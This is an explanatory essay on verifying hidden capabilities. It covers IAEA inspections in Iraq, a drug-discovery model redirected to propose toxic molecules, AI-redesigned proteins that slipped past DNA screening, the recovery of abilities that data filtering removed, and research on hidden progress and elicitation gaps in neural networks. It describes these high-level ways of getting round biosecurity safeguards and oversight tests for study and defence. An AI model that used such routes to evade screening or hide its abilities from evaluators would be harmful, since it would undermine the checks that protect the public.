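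Former inspectors disagree about how useful sampling was in Iraq. Baute recalls that particles from Tarmiya helped force officials to admit that the site was not an ordinary electrical factory. Kelley thinks the technique added little there and sometimes misled inspectors. Several samples had been contaminated at the agency, which led it to wrongly accuse Iraq. The agency later introduced strict controls to prevent contamination. These mattered as much as the technique, because a more sensitive test can also pick up more of the tester's own mistakes.

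In 1997 the agency adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that gives inspectors wider rights and that each country can choose to add to its existing agreement. Baute complains that journalists describe it as access "anytime, anywhere", which inspectors had only in Iraq. He calls the Iraqi arrangements "dream conditions" and doubts that any country would accept them without losing a war. Canada's representative had similarly warned at the board meeting in September 1991 that the agency might not have such authority the next time a country cheated.

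With more kinds of information, the agency also began to assess each state as a whole instead of judging each declared facility separately. Analysts use the state's declaration, inspectors' observations and outside sources to build what Baute calls a "coherent picture" of a country's nuclear work and of the industry that could support it. They look for contradictions, which inspectors investigate on their next visit. If all goes well, the agency can reach a "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This can be slow even with a willing government, as it was for South Africa, which had to wait until 2010.

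The reform was meant to have the agency assess whole states, but in Libya it went back to counting nuclear material. After Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003, two inspectors, Kelley and a French colleague, found furnaces in its missile factories that could have melted uranium for a bomb. The agency put the factories on a monitoring list but soon removed them because they handled no nuclear material. Kelley argues that the agency threw away its knowledge of an important capability, though he has a stake in the matter because he helped find the furnaces.

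### The claims of 2002 and 2003

By 1998 the IAEA had destroyed or removed every part of Iraq's nuclear programme that it had found. Its new director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no indications that Iraq could still make nuclear weapons. He added in an IAEA article at the time that "no indication" did not mean "no existence". Inspectors left that December, with air strikes imminent, and did not return for four years. The agency kept studying satellite images but could not say whether Iraq was complying.

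American intelligence agencies went further in a classified estimate of October 2002, summarised in *Key Judgments* (2002). Most of them believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. A comparison by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, sets out the main evidence and the dissent. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, magnets and machine tools, all of which could help to make centrifuges. Most agencies found this evidence "compelling", but the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it inadequate. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme but doubted that the tubes were part of it.

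The public heard a more confident version. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), released the same month, repeats much of the classified text but drops "We judge that" from its opening sentence and omits a pointer to the State Department's dissent. It also leaves out the agencies' admission, in the same passage of the classified summary, that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. The agencies had written that they were probably seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts, but the public paper states as fact that Iraq "hides large portions" of them.

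Both versions cite the discoveries of 1991 as proof of how well Iraq could hide things. Those discoveries were a fair reason to distrust an Iraqi denial, but they were much weaker evidence that Iraq had something to hide in 2002, because its skill at concealment could explain a lack of evidence whether or not a programme existed.

Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 27 January 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that they had found no revived programme. He thought that with a few more months and active Iraqi help, the agency should be able to give credible assurance that there was none. By 7 March, when he presented *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq: An Update*, his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 that nobody had inspected before.

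The inspectors had also checked Iraq's claim that the tubes were for copying a foreign rocket. They examined designs, purchase records and minutes of meetings, and traced the tubes' dimensions to measurements that Iraqi engineers had taken from a few imported rockets before 1987. Several committees had then changed the specifications as the project struggled. The inspectors concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. Buying the tubes still broke UN sanctions, so Iraq had a reason for secrecy even if it wanted them only for rockets.

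None of the magnets that Iraq declared could be used directly in a centrifuge, but the inspectors thought Iraqi engineers probably knew how to make suitable ones, and the inspectors planned to keep monitoring this. Several governments had supplied documents about Niger selling uranium to Iraq. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that the documents were not authentic.

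ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Nine days later, the American government advised him to withdraw his inspectors from Baghdad (IAEA, 2003), and the invasion began that week.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The American government set up the Iraq Survey Group after the invasion. Its experts could travel freely around the occupied country, question captured officials and read Iraqi government files. The group concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since then. It found no sign that Iraq had looked for uranium abroad after 1991. One letter showed that an Iraqi embassy had turned down an offer of uranium from a Ugandan businessman in 2001.

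The group did find things the inspectors had missed. Two scientists had kept documents and components from the old enrichment work, hoping to use them again. Iraq had also raised the pay of its former weapons scientists and stopped them leaving. Several military projects, including one to make magnets, could have helped a future centrifuge programme, though the group saw no evidence that this was their purpose.

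*Regime Strategic Intent*, another part of the group's findings, concludes that Saddam wanted to regain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction once sanctions had ended. He had no written plan, and his deputies inferred the goal from years of working for him and from occasional remarks. President George W. Bush said the findings proved that Saddam had kept the knowledge, materials, means and intent to produce such weapons. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, answered that the government had claimed before the war that Iraq already had them. The group found that Iraq had the knowledge and intent to make nuclear weapons, but nothing close to the means.

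Kelley blames the false alarm partly on a loss of expertise. He writes that experienced CIA analysts had moved on after 1998, and that their successors recycled suspicions inspectors had settled years earlier. This is the view of a former member of the inspection team, and his claim that nobody at the CIA worked on Iraq after 1998 is hard to believe given the detail in the estimate. Iraq's conduct also contributed. It had lied repeatedly until 1995, and FAS reports that in 1998 the agency still could not reconcile Iraq's claim to have abandoned the programme in 1991 with its later efforts to hide documents and equipment.

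### What finding nothing can prove

A clean inspection is worth more when the inspectors would probably have found the thing they were looking for. Let p be the chance, before they look, that a secret programme exists, and let d be the chance that they would detect it if it did. To keep the sum simple, assume they never report a programme that isn't there. If they find nothing, the chance that a programme exists becomes

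p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd).

Finding nothing is stronger evidence that no programme exists when inspectors have more access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme exists. If inspectors see only a few declared buildings and have a 5% chance of detecting it, finding nothing lowers the analyst's estimate to about 49%. If they can go anywhere and have a 90% chance of detecting it, the estimate falls to about 9%. The inspections before 1991 were closer to the first case and those of 2003 to the second.

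The conclusion also depends on the analyst's starting estimate. An analyst who was 90% sure of a programme would still put the chance at 47% after the more thorough inspection found nothing. People could therefore disagree in good faith in March 2003, but a clean result from a strong inspection should have lowered everyone's confidence. An analyst who attributes every clean result to good concealment is in effect setting d close to zero, so the estimate barely moves.

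The way to avoid this is to establish how well a method works before relying on its results. The agency did this in Iraq, where it repeatedly tested rivers for the traces that nuclear work leaves in water. It found no sign of prohibited activity, and the IAEA (1998) reports that the surveys also confirmed how sensitive the technique was. Kelley, who had a low opinion of sampling in general, accepts these results as useful evidence that Iraq was not secretly producing plutonium.

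Detection also depends on what inspectors are looking for. They are more likely to find an enrichment plant, which needs buildings, power and a large staff, than a box of documents kept in a house. In 1998 the agency thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept papers, sample components and perhaps some unenriched uranium, even though it saw no sign of a working programme. Later finds supported this assumption. The Iraq Survey Group recovered the two scientists' papers and components, and in 2014 some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul.

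## A drug-discovery model that could also design poisons

In 2021 the staff of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, found that their software could propose chemical weapons, a possibility none of them had considered. The ability was a by-product of their search for safe medicines, so the company, unlike the Soviet Union and Iraq, had no hidden weapons work for an inspector to uncover.

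### The experiment

The Swiss government runs a conference every two years on what advances in chemistry and biology could mean for the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The organizers invited the company to speak about how drug-discovery AI might be misused. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, two of its scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, described what they did next. Their co-authors were Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi, who works at the Swiss institute that organizes the conference.

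The company used a generative model, a program that generates designs for new molecules, together with predictors that estimate what each molecule would do in the body. Normally, a predicted useful medical effect raised a molecule's score and predicted toxicity lowered it, and these scores guided the generator towards higher-scoring designs. For the talk, the scientists made predicted toxicity raise the score instead.

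In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the model produced about 40,000 molecules that passed the scientists' threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, which the scientists identified by checking public databases. Many others were new, and the predictors rated some as more toxic than the known agents.

The authors admit they had been naive. They had vaguely heard of security concerns about germs and toxic chemicals, but assumed these didn't apply to people who worked on computers. Even their projects on Ebola and nerve toxins had not made them think about misuse. They also knew of no recent paper on toxicity prediction that discussed it.

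### Why one model could do both

A program must be able to recognise toxic molecules to keep them out of its results. Suppose a predictor ranks a thousand molecules from least to most toxic. A chemist looking for a medicine can use that list, but so can one looking for a poison, by starting from the other end. Making the ranking more accurate helps them both. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of methods for designing cancer drugs, describes generative methods as "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise".

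But a model that is good at avoiding a hazard is not necessarily as good at producing it. A drug company needs its predictor to separate safe molecules from harmful ones, and the predictor may do this well but be poor at telling harmful molecules from deadly ones. Its accuracy in ordinary use is therefore a reason to test for the dangerous ability, but doesn't show that the model has it.

The usual measures of success would not have prompted anyone to run that test. A drug-discovery company tracks how closely its predictions match laboratory results and how many promising, low-toxicity candidates its software finds. Managers and investors see better toxicity prediction as a way to avoid failed drugs. It may also help someone search for poisons, but the company had not measured that because it had never used the model to look for them.

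The accuracy figures measured knowledge that a poisoner could use, unlike a benchmark with no questions on a dangerous skill, but everyone read them as measures of safety. Recognizing the danger required only a question about misuse, not secret documents or special access, and the scientists could answer that question within a day. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a later language model, similarly gained hacking skill from general training in coding, though nobody had aimed for it.

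### How much of the alarm was justified

Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, and the authors did not check whether anyone could. The molecules were only predicted to be toxic. They were also quite unlike those the toxicity predictor had learned from, which tends to make predictions less reliable. Choosing the highest scorers from a very large set makes this worse, because it favours molecules whose toxicity the predictor has overestimated. The number of dangerous molecules may therefore be far below 40,000. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the main American scientific advisory body, notes that laboratory tests are still needed to find out whether a designed protein or molecule works.

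The known warfare agents among the results are better evidence, because they show that some of the molecules were real poisons. The model generated them even though they were not in its training data. This is less surprising given that the scientists had directed the search toward molecules similar to a known weapon.

Turning even a real poison into a usable weapon takes ingredients, skilled chemists, a way to produce it without being killed and a means of delivery. A month after the paper appeared, the computational scientist Chris von Csefalvay published a sceptical reply, *A different shade of grey* (2022), which called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many such weapons already exist. A shortage of designs is not the main obstacle for either governments or amateurs. A government that wants a chemical weapon can use an agent whose effects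 its chemists already know, while an amateur with 40,000 chemical structures on a hard disk still lacks nearly everything else needed to make one.

This is a strong objection to the idea that the software brought a chemical attack much closer. It is weaker against the researchers' concern about new substances, since official controls rely partly on lists of known chemicals. A new design could therefore be more useful to a capable group trying to avoid detection than to an amateur, though the experiment did not test this either. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* fairly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, but not that the resulting molecules were toxic.

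The result still attracted official attention. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers briefed the White House science office and that Lentzos hoped the work would be a "springboard" for policy. The researchers kept the details of their method out of the published paper, promised to restrict access to any models the company offered to outsiders, and called for training that would make scientists consider misuse earlier.

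### Biological design models

Biologists now use AI in a similar way to design proteins and DNA. These models learn patterns from many biological sequences, much as a language model learns from text. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model that can design a treatment for a virus may also be able to help someone make the virus more dangerous.

Some of these designs have already passed the laboratory stage, which the 2022 molecules never reached. McPhillips (2026), in *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings*, reported that scientists had used AI to create viruses with genomes unlike those of any known natural virus. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes AI-generated genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. It also describes the concern that similar methods could work for viruses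 with pandemic potential. Making a bacteriophage does not show that anyone can use these methods to make a virus with pandemic potential. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes recent progress in biological AI tools as steady and incremental.

Few developers report checking their models for such abilities. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly half of them for designing proteins or small molecules such as drugs. Only 2.3% of the models had reported tests for dangerous abilities, and 3.2% had any documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models. Of the models outside that category, 1.4% had a safeguard.

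These figures suggest that most developers have not publicly addressed whether their models could be misused, the question that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals faced in 2021. But many of the remaining models may have no serious harmful use. Epoch AI also used AI to extract most of the data from published papers, and it could see little of what drug companies build in-house.

Training computation is a poor guide to which of these models need attention. The largest training runs for specialised biology models use about a hundredth of the computation of leading general-purpose models. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits progress in biology more than computation does. A legal threshold on training computation could therefore miss a small biology model that needs attention.

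Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but a biological design model has no comparable defence because it cannot detect what its user intends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that preventing misuse must depend mostly on controls outside the model, such as limits on who may use it. Those limits are hard to enforce once anyone can download the model's weights.

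Some developers have instead tried to stop the ability from forming by leaving data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes used such filtering to justify releasing their models' weights.

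*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests how well filtering works by comparing pairs of models that differ only in their training data. The researchers trained versions of a widely used protein model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. They then tested each model on filling in hidden parts of a protein, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

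Filtering made the models worse at tasks on viral proteins but barely harmed their performance on other proteins. The effect was larger in bigger models. On the mutation task, going from the smallest model to the largest improved filtered models only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. A developer can therefore remove much of one ability and keep the benefits of a larger model elsewhere.

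However, Maiwald and colleagues and a separate group that included the AI company Scale found that people with access to a filtered model's weights can recover abilities that filtering was meant to remove. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is useful but not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the relevant data. They are fairly hopeful about controlling data, because their models had to be trained on proteins from a virus family to predict them well. The 2022 chemistry model, by contrast, generated known weapons that were not in its training data. The two systems are too different to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason to test filtering separately in each field.

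The tests also don't show how much safer filtering makes a model. An overseer could use them to confirm that filtering had reduced a model's skill at predicting viral proteins, but Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects such skill in these models to the ability to cause harm.

Withholding a model's code or some details of its method, as the researchers did in 2022, may also offer less protection as AI improves at programming, because AI agents could recreate the model without them. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate published tools from limited information.

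### Screening DNA orders

A protein design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein. Researchers commonly order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist supplier, and suppliers use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. This check applies regardless of which model produced the design or the model's stated purpose. It would not have covered the 2022 molecules, which were small chemicals, not proteins.

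Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, habitually looks for harmful uses of new technology, which led him to ask whether AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software would miss them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* traces the research to this question. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had asked a similar question only after an invitation from a weapons conference.

The team used three openly available models to generate 76,080 sequences, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' article *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that existing screening software could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins. They then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved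 detection of the versions most likely to work like the originals.

The patches have since held up fairly well. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four patched tools on a harder version of the task. Two performed robustly without further changes and exceeded the standards in the American government's screening framework. The other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still urges developing other screening methods, because the design tools keep changing. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, thought it would be harder to predict which proteins could be dangerous before anyone has made them.

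As in 2022, the original study took place entirely on computers. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, acknowledge that the weakness was real enough to fix, but its severity remains unclear because nobody had tested the redesigned proteins in a laboratory. Their follow-up uses harmless proteins as stand-ins so that researchers can study, without making a toxin, whether redesigned proteins still work.

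Teran reports that American lawmakers have introduced the first serious bipartisan legislation to require DNA screening. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues for also reviewing risks earlier in development, which would let developers consider misuse while they can still change what they build.

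## Neural networks that learn while their scores stay flat

Reviewing a model during development helps only if the tests can detect an ability while it is still forming. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where the usual tests could not. Small neural networks trained on a puzzle stayed near 50% accuracy, no better than tossing a coin, for most of the training, then rose quickly to 100%. Inside the networks, progress had been steady from early on. The puzzle is artificial and harmless, but simple enough that the researchers could partly prove what was happening.

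### A puzzle with no partial credit

In a task called *sparse parity*, the network's input is a row of n entries, each randomly +1 or −1. The row's label is the product of the entries in a small number of positions, k, which are hidden from the network. If the hidden positions are 4, 17 and 30, and they contain +1, −1 and −1, the label is +1. The network has to learn from labelled rows to predict the labels of new ones.

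With 50 entries and three hidden positions, there are 50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6 = 19,600 possible triples. Suppose the hidden positions are 4, 17 and 30, and someone who has worked out the first two multiplies entries 4, 17 and 9. The result matches the label only when entry 9 equals entry 30, which happens half the time. A person who knows none of the positions also scores 50%, so accuracy doesn't show how close a guess is until all three positions are right.

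Barak and colleagues tried the puzzle on many designs, including two-layer networks, a simplified version of the transformer (the design behind most language models) and even networks with a single unit. For rows of up to 30 entries with two to four hidden positions, every main design could solve it within 100,000 training steps, though not in every run. In their training curves for the 50-entry version, almost all the designs had error that stayed flat for a long time and then fell fast. The *loss*, the finer-grained measure of error that training tries to reduce, did the same. In the other two designs, the error fell steadily from the start, so the plateau depends partly on how the network is built.

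### How the right entries get ahead

At each step, training calculates a *gradient*, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. To follow this process exactly, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that splits the row into k equal groups, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. They assumed each group contains one hidden position. Since 50 does not divide by three, the example here uses 51 entries in three groups of 17, with every weight starting at 1.

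1. Multiplying out the three sums gives 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 products, each made of one entry from each group. One of these is the right triple, which always equals the label.
2. Each of the other 4,912 products matches the label only half the time, so over many rows their effects cancel out.
3. The average gradient therefore pushes up the weights on the three hidden entries and leaves the other 48 alone.
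4. The push on each of those three weights equals the product of the other two. When all three are 1, the push is 1. When they have grown to 2, it is 4, so the lead grows faster and faster.

At first this makes no difference to the network's answers, which depend on whether each group's sum is positive or negative. As long as the hidden entry's weight is below 2, it determines the sign only when the group's 16 irrelevant entries cancel exactly, just as at the start. The weight can therefore almost double without changing a single answer. During this time no accuracy test could detect the progress, however many questions it had.

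The table shows the results for this example, assuming training follows the average gradient smoothly. It gives time as a share of the time needed to reach perfect accuracy.

| Weight on each hidden entry | Share of training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0–53% | 50.4% |
| 2 to 4 | 53–80% | 58.1% |
| 4 to 6 | 80–89% | 74.6% |
| 6 to 8 | 89–93% | 89.3% |
| 8 to 16 | 93–100% | 96.9% or more |
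| Above 16 | Complete | 100% |

Barak and colleagues proved that the plateau takes up more of the training as the groups get larger. Let T(0.49) be the time at which the error first falls to 49%, and T(0) the time at which it reaches zero. For k of at least 3, and m entries in each group,

T(0.49) ÷ T(0) ≥ 1 − O(m^(1 − k/2)),

where O(…) means at most some fixed multiple of the expression in brackets. With three hidden positions, the share of time left after the plateau shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. In the example above, the plateau lasts for about half the training. With 1,001 entries in each group, it would last for about 90%.

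Real training estimates the gradient from a limited batch of rows, so the irrelevant weights also move randomly. The weights on the hidden entries still move further because the gradient keeps pushing them in the same direction, while the random movements tend to cancel. A further theorem shows that the idealised network almost always succeeds with a suitable schedule of step sizes, even when trained on one row at a time.

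In ordinary networks, the average gradient also moves the irrelevant weights, but it tends to move the relevant ones more. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn this way when k is even and the batches are very large. They could not prove it for all the networks that succeeded in their experiments, but their measurements suggest that the gap between relevant and irrelevant gradient entries was large enough in those networks too.

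### Ruling out luck

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject another possible explanation for a flat score followed by sudden success, which they call "stumbling in the dark". On this explanation, the network changes at random until it happens to hit the answer, so there is no hidden progress to find.

They repeated the training a million times on a small version of the puzzle, and no run finished much sooner than usual. Random guessing would have produced some early finishes, because each guess has the same chance of being right. Networks that started with the same weights also tended to finish at about the same time, even when they trained on different rows. Making a network wider should speed up a random search, but beyond a certain width the networks finished no sooner. In small versions of the puzzle, training time depended heavily on the number of hidden positions, whereas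 the time for a blind search through possible weights would grow exponentially with the length of the row.

The researchers also measured the progress directly, using the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This *hidden progress measure* grew during the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on random labels, which contain nothing to learn.

An overseer would need access to a model's weights, including versions saved during training, to calculate such a measure. The measure would also be hard to interpret. Barak and colleagues knew what the movement meant because they had set the puzzle. A large language model learns many things at once, and movement in its weights doesn't show whether it is getting better at chemistry or at rhyming.

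### Grokking

*Grokking* is a similar delay in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest until it had been through the training set about 10,000 times.

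The researchers examined the inner workings of the finished network and found that it converted numbers into rotations around a circle and combined the rotations. They then measured how much each earlier version of the network relied on this method. The network had developed the method gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its ordinary scores stayed flat. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only when training began to remove the memorised answers.

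An overseer can learn more from this measure than from the movement of weights, because it shows which ability is forming. But the researchers could design it only after they understood the finished network, and they acknowledge that they could not have used it to predict when the jump would come.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reach

A network may also have fully learned to do something before its users can get it to do it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied this with diffusion models, a common type of image generator. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. The prompts were numbers that specified colour and size. To get the picture right, a model had to treat colour and size as separate properties that it could recombine.

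With ordinary prompts, the model could draw small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five training runs, but in others it never could. The researchers then tried two other methods on versions of the models saved during training. One was to add or subtract the part of the model's internal signal that corresponded to a property such as "blue". The other was to prompt for a stronger blue than any in the training pictures. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

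The interventions could not have supplied the ability by themselves, because they failed on earlier versions of the model. In another test, the researchers took the component that processes prompts from a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions. With this component, versions from about the point in training when the other interventions began to work, and later, could respond to ordinary prompts. This suggests that the models spent the later part of training learning to connect prompts to an ability they already had.

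Park and colleagues found a larger gap with photographs of celebrities' faces. They tested whether a model could combine "female" with "wearing a hat", a combination left out of its training. Ordinary prompts still failed after two million training steps, but intervening inside the model produced the right pictures. From ordinary prompts alone, the researchers would have concluded that the model could not do this.

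Unlike in grokking, the ability seemed to form suddenly even inside the model, so measuring gradual internal progress might not have given much warning. In both kinds of experiment, the ordinary test detected the ability late. Park and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with artificial images and simple properties. They also knew which property to look for and how to adjust it, so their method would help an overseer check for a suspected ability but not discover one that nobody had thought of.

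### Whether sudden jumps are real

Researchers have often reported *emergent abilities*, skills that language models suddenly acquire once they reach a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these sudden gains come from how researchers score the models' answers.

A simple calculation illustrates their argument. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p⁵. If p rises from 50% to 80%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 33%, and at 95% it reaches 77%. A researcher who gives marks only for perfect answers will see almost no progress and then a steep climb, even though counting the wrong digits would show the model improving all along.

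Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On multiplication and addition problems, the jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also found that, in a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

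Critics reply that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, measuring the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which can rise by any amount. Performance still started to improve only after the model's overall training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the cut-off would not count this as a jump, though most people would call the last step one.

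Evidence from inside training also supports the critics. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) studied two small language models whose overall loss curves were smooth. They split the loss into changes on individual examples and along particular directions in the space of weights, then grouped examples that improved at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, they found the skill of carrying a digit, which they had missed when grouping examples by ordinary loss. In a model trained on Wikipedia, they found particular points of grammar. Many of these skills improved abruptly, but at different times, so the average looked smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt changes that appeared at the same time in several continuous measures.

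The dispute is therefore partly about which jumps to count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests trusting a claimed jump more if it still appears when the metric, data and prompt change, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it.

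If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a model can improve for a long time while its headline score stays near zero, so their argument gives overseers no reason to relax. A better way of scoring the same answers would reveal this hidden progress, but it may fail where the loss is also flat, as it was in most of the sparse parity experiments. It is also of limited use where only complete success matters. For example, a computer program that is nearly right may not run, and so may do none of the harm that a working version could.

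### Predicting an ability by fine-tuning smaller models

If a jump is real, plotting the scores of today's models gives little warning of it, because scores at chance level look the same whether the next model will succeed or fail. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to get some information from models that still fail.

They noticed that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples shift the point further. So they fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples and fitted a curve,

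E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples and E is the level of training loss at which performance begins to rise above chance. The constants k, α and C come from fitting the curve to the results. By following the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, they could estimate when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on models whose results they could check. They made predictions using versions of a model with 3 billion weights, nearly all of which performed at about chance level, and compared them with models of 7 and 13 billion weights. The predictions were accurate on all four tasks. How far ahead they could see depended on the task:

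| Task | How far ahead, as a multiple of training computation |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

They also made a prediction that they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights, failed almost completely on a set of hard programming problems. The method predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to succeed at around 325 billion weights, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion.

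A warning that covers models trained with two to four times as much computation could help a company decide what to test before its next training run. The researchers point out that this range is far smaller than the thousandfold range over which OpenAI forecast an ability that had already begun to show. They also tested only models built and trained in much the same way.

The method needs examples of the task, so somebody has to suspect the ability first. It could have helped a company already worried about hacking, but it would not have led the staff of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to ask about poisons. Snell and colleagues also don't know why it works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that has yet to happen, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. In the second case, the weak models were always more capable than their scores suggested, like Park and colleagues' image generators.

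### From small networks to large models

Experiments on small networks have shown that hidden progress can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial models. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* describes its setting as heavily idealised. Kangaslahti and colleagues used models with 9 and 40 million weights, and their method would take a lot of resources to apply to much larger ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over to large language models, which are trained on far more data and usually go through it far fewer times.

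Some of the same patterns appear in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes components called induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it saw earlier in the same text. In the models studied, these formed during a short period, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) into training. The models' ability to learn from earlier text improved sharply at the same time, but the overall loss showed only a small bump, so someone who tracked only the loss could easily have missed the change.

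*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) mainly studied small transformers stuck on a plateau. The models had often found part of the solution and were slowly learning which parts of the input to use. They also tended to repeat themselves, and their internal representations of different words became nearly identical. Gopalani and Hu found both symptoms early in the training of two families of large language models, Pythia and OLMo. This makes it less likely that the small models were a special case, though these symptoms are weaker evidence than the hidden progress itself.

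Other work suggests that a plateau can depend on details of the training. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), researchers froze the deeper layers of a network, and its first layer kept learning useful features while the loss stayed flat. The loss fell when they let the deeper layers train again. Unfreezing just one layer was enough to remove the plateau, provided it came directly after the first. One reading is that progress stays hidden when the rest of the network can't yet use what one part has learned. If so, the amount of hidden progress may vary a good deal between models, and a result from one design is a poor guide to another.

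The most serious gap is in prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers find a mechanism in a finished model, then look back through saved versions to see when it began to form. This can help explain how a known ability arose, but an overseer who wants to stop a dangerous one must recognise the sign before knowing what it will become. The survey adds that if a little extra training can produce a new ability, testing a model partway through training gives only limited assurance about the finished version. A developer that tests early would still have to test again at the end.

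## How much ability a test leaves undiscovered

Even a test of the finished model can leave an elicitation gap, the difference between what the model can do and what the test shows. Measuring that gap requires knowing the model's full ability, which is what the test was meant to establish. Researchers can get around this problem by hiding a known ability in a model and seeing which methods recover it, or by giving a model more and more computation and recording how far its score rises.

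### A common unit for elicitation

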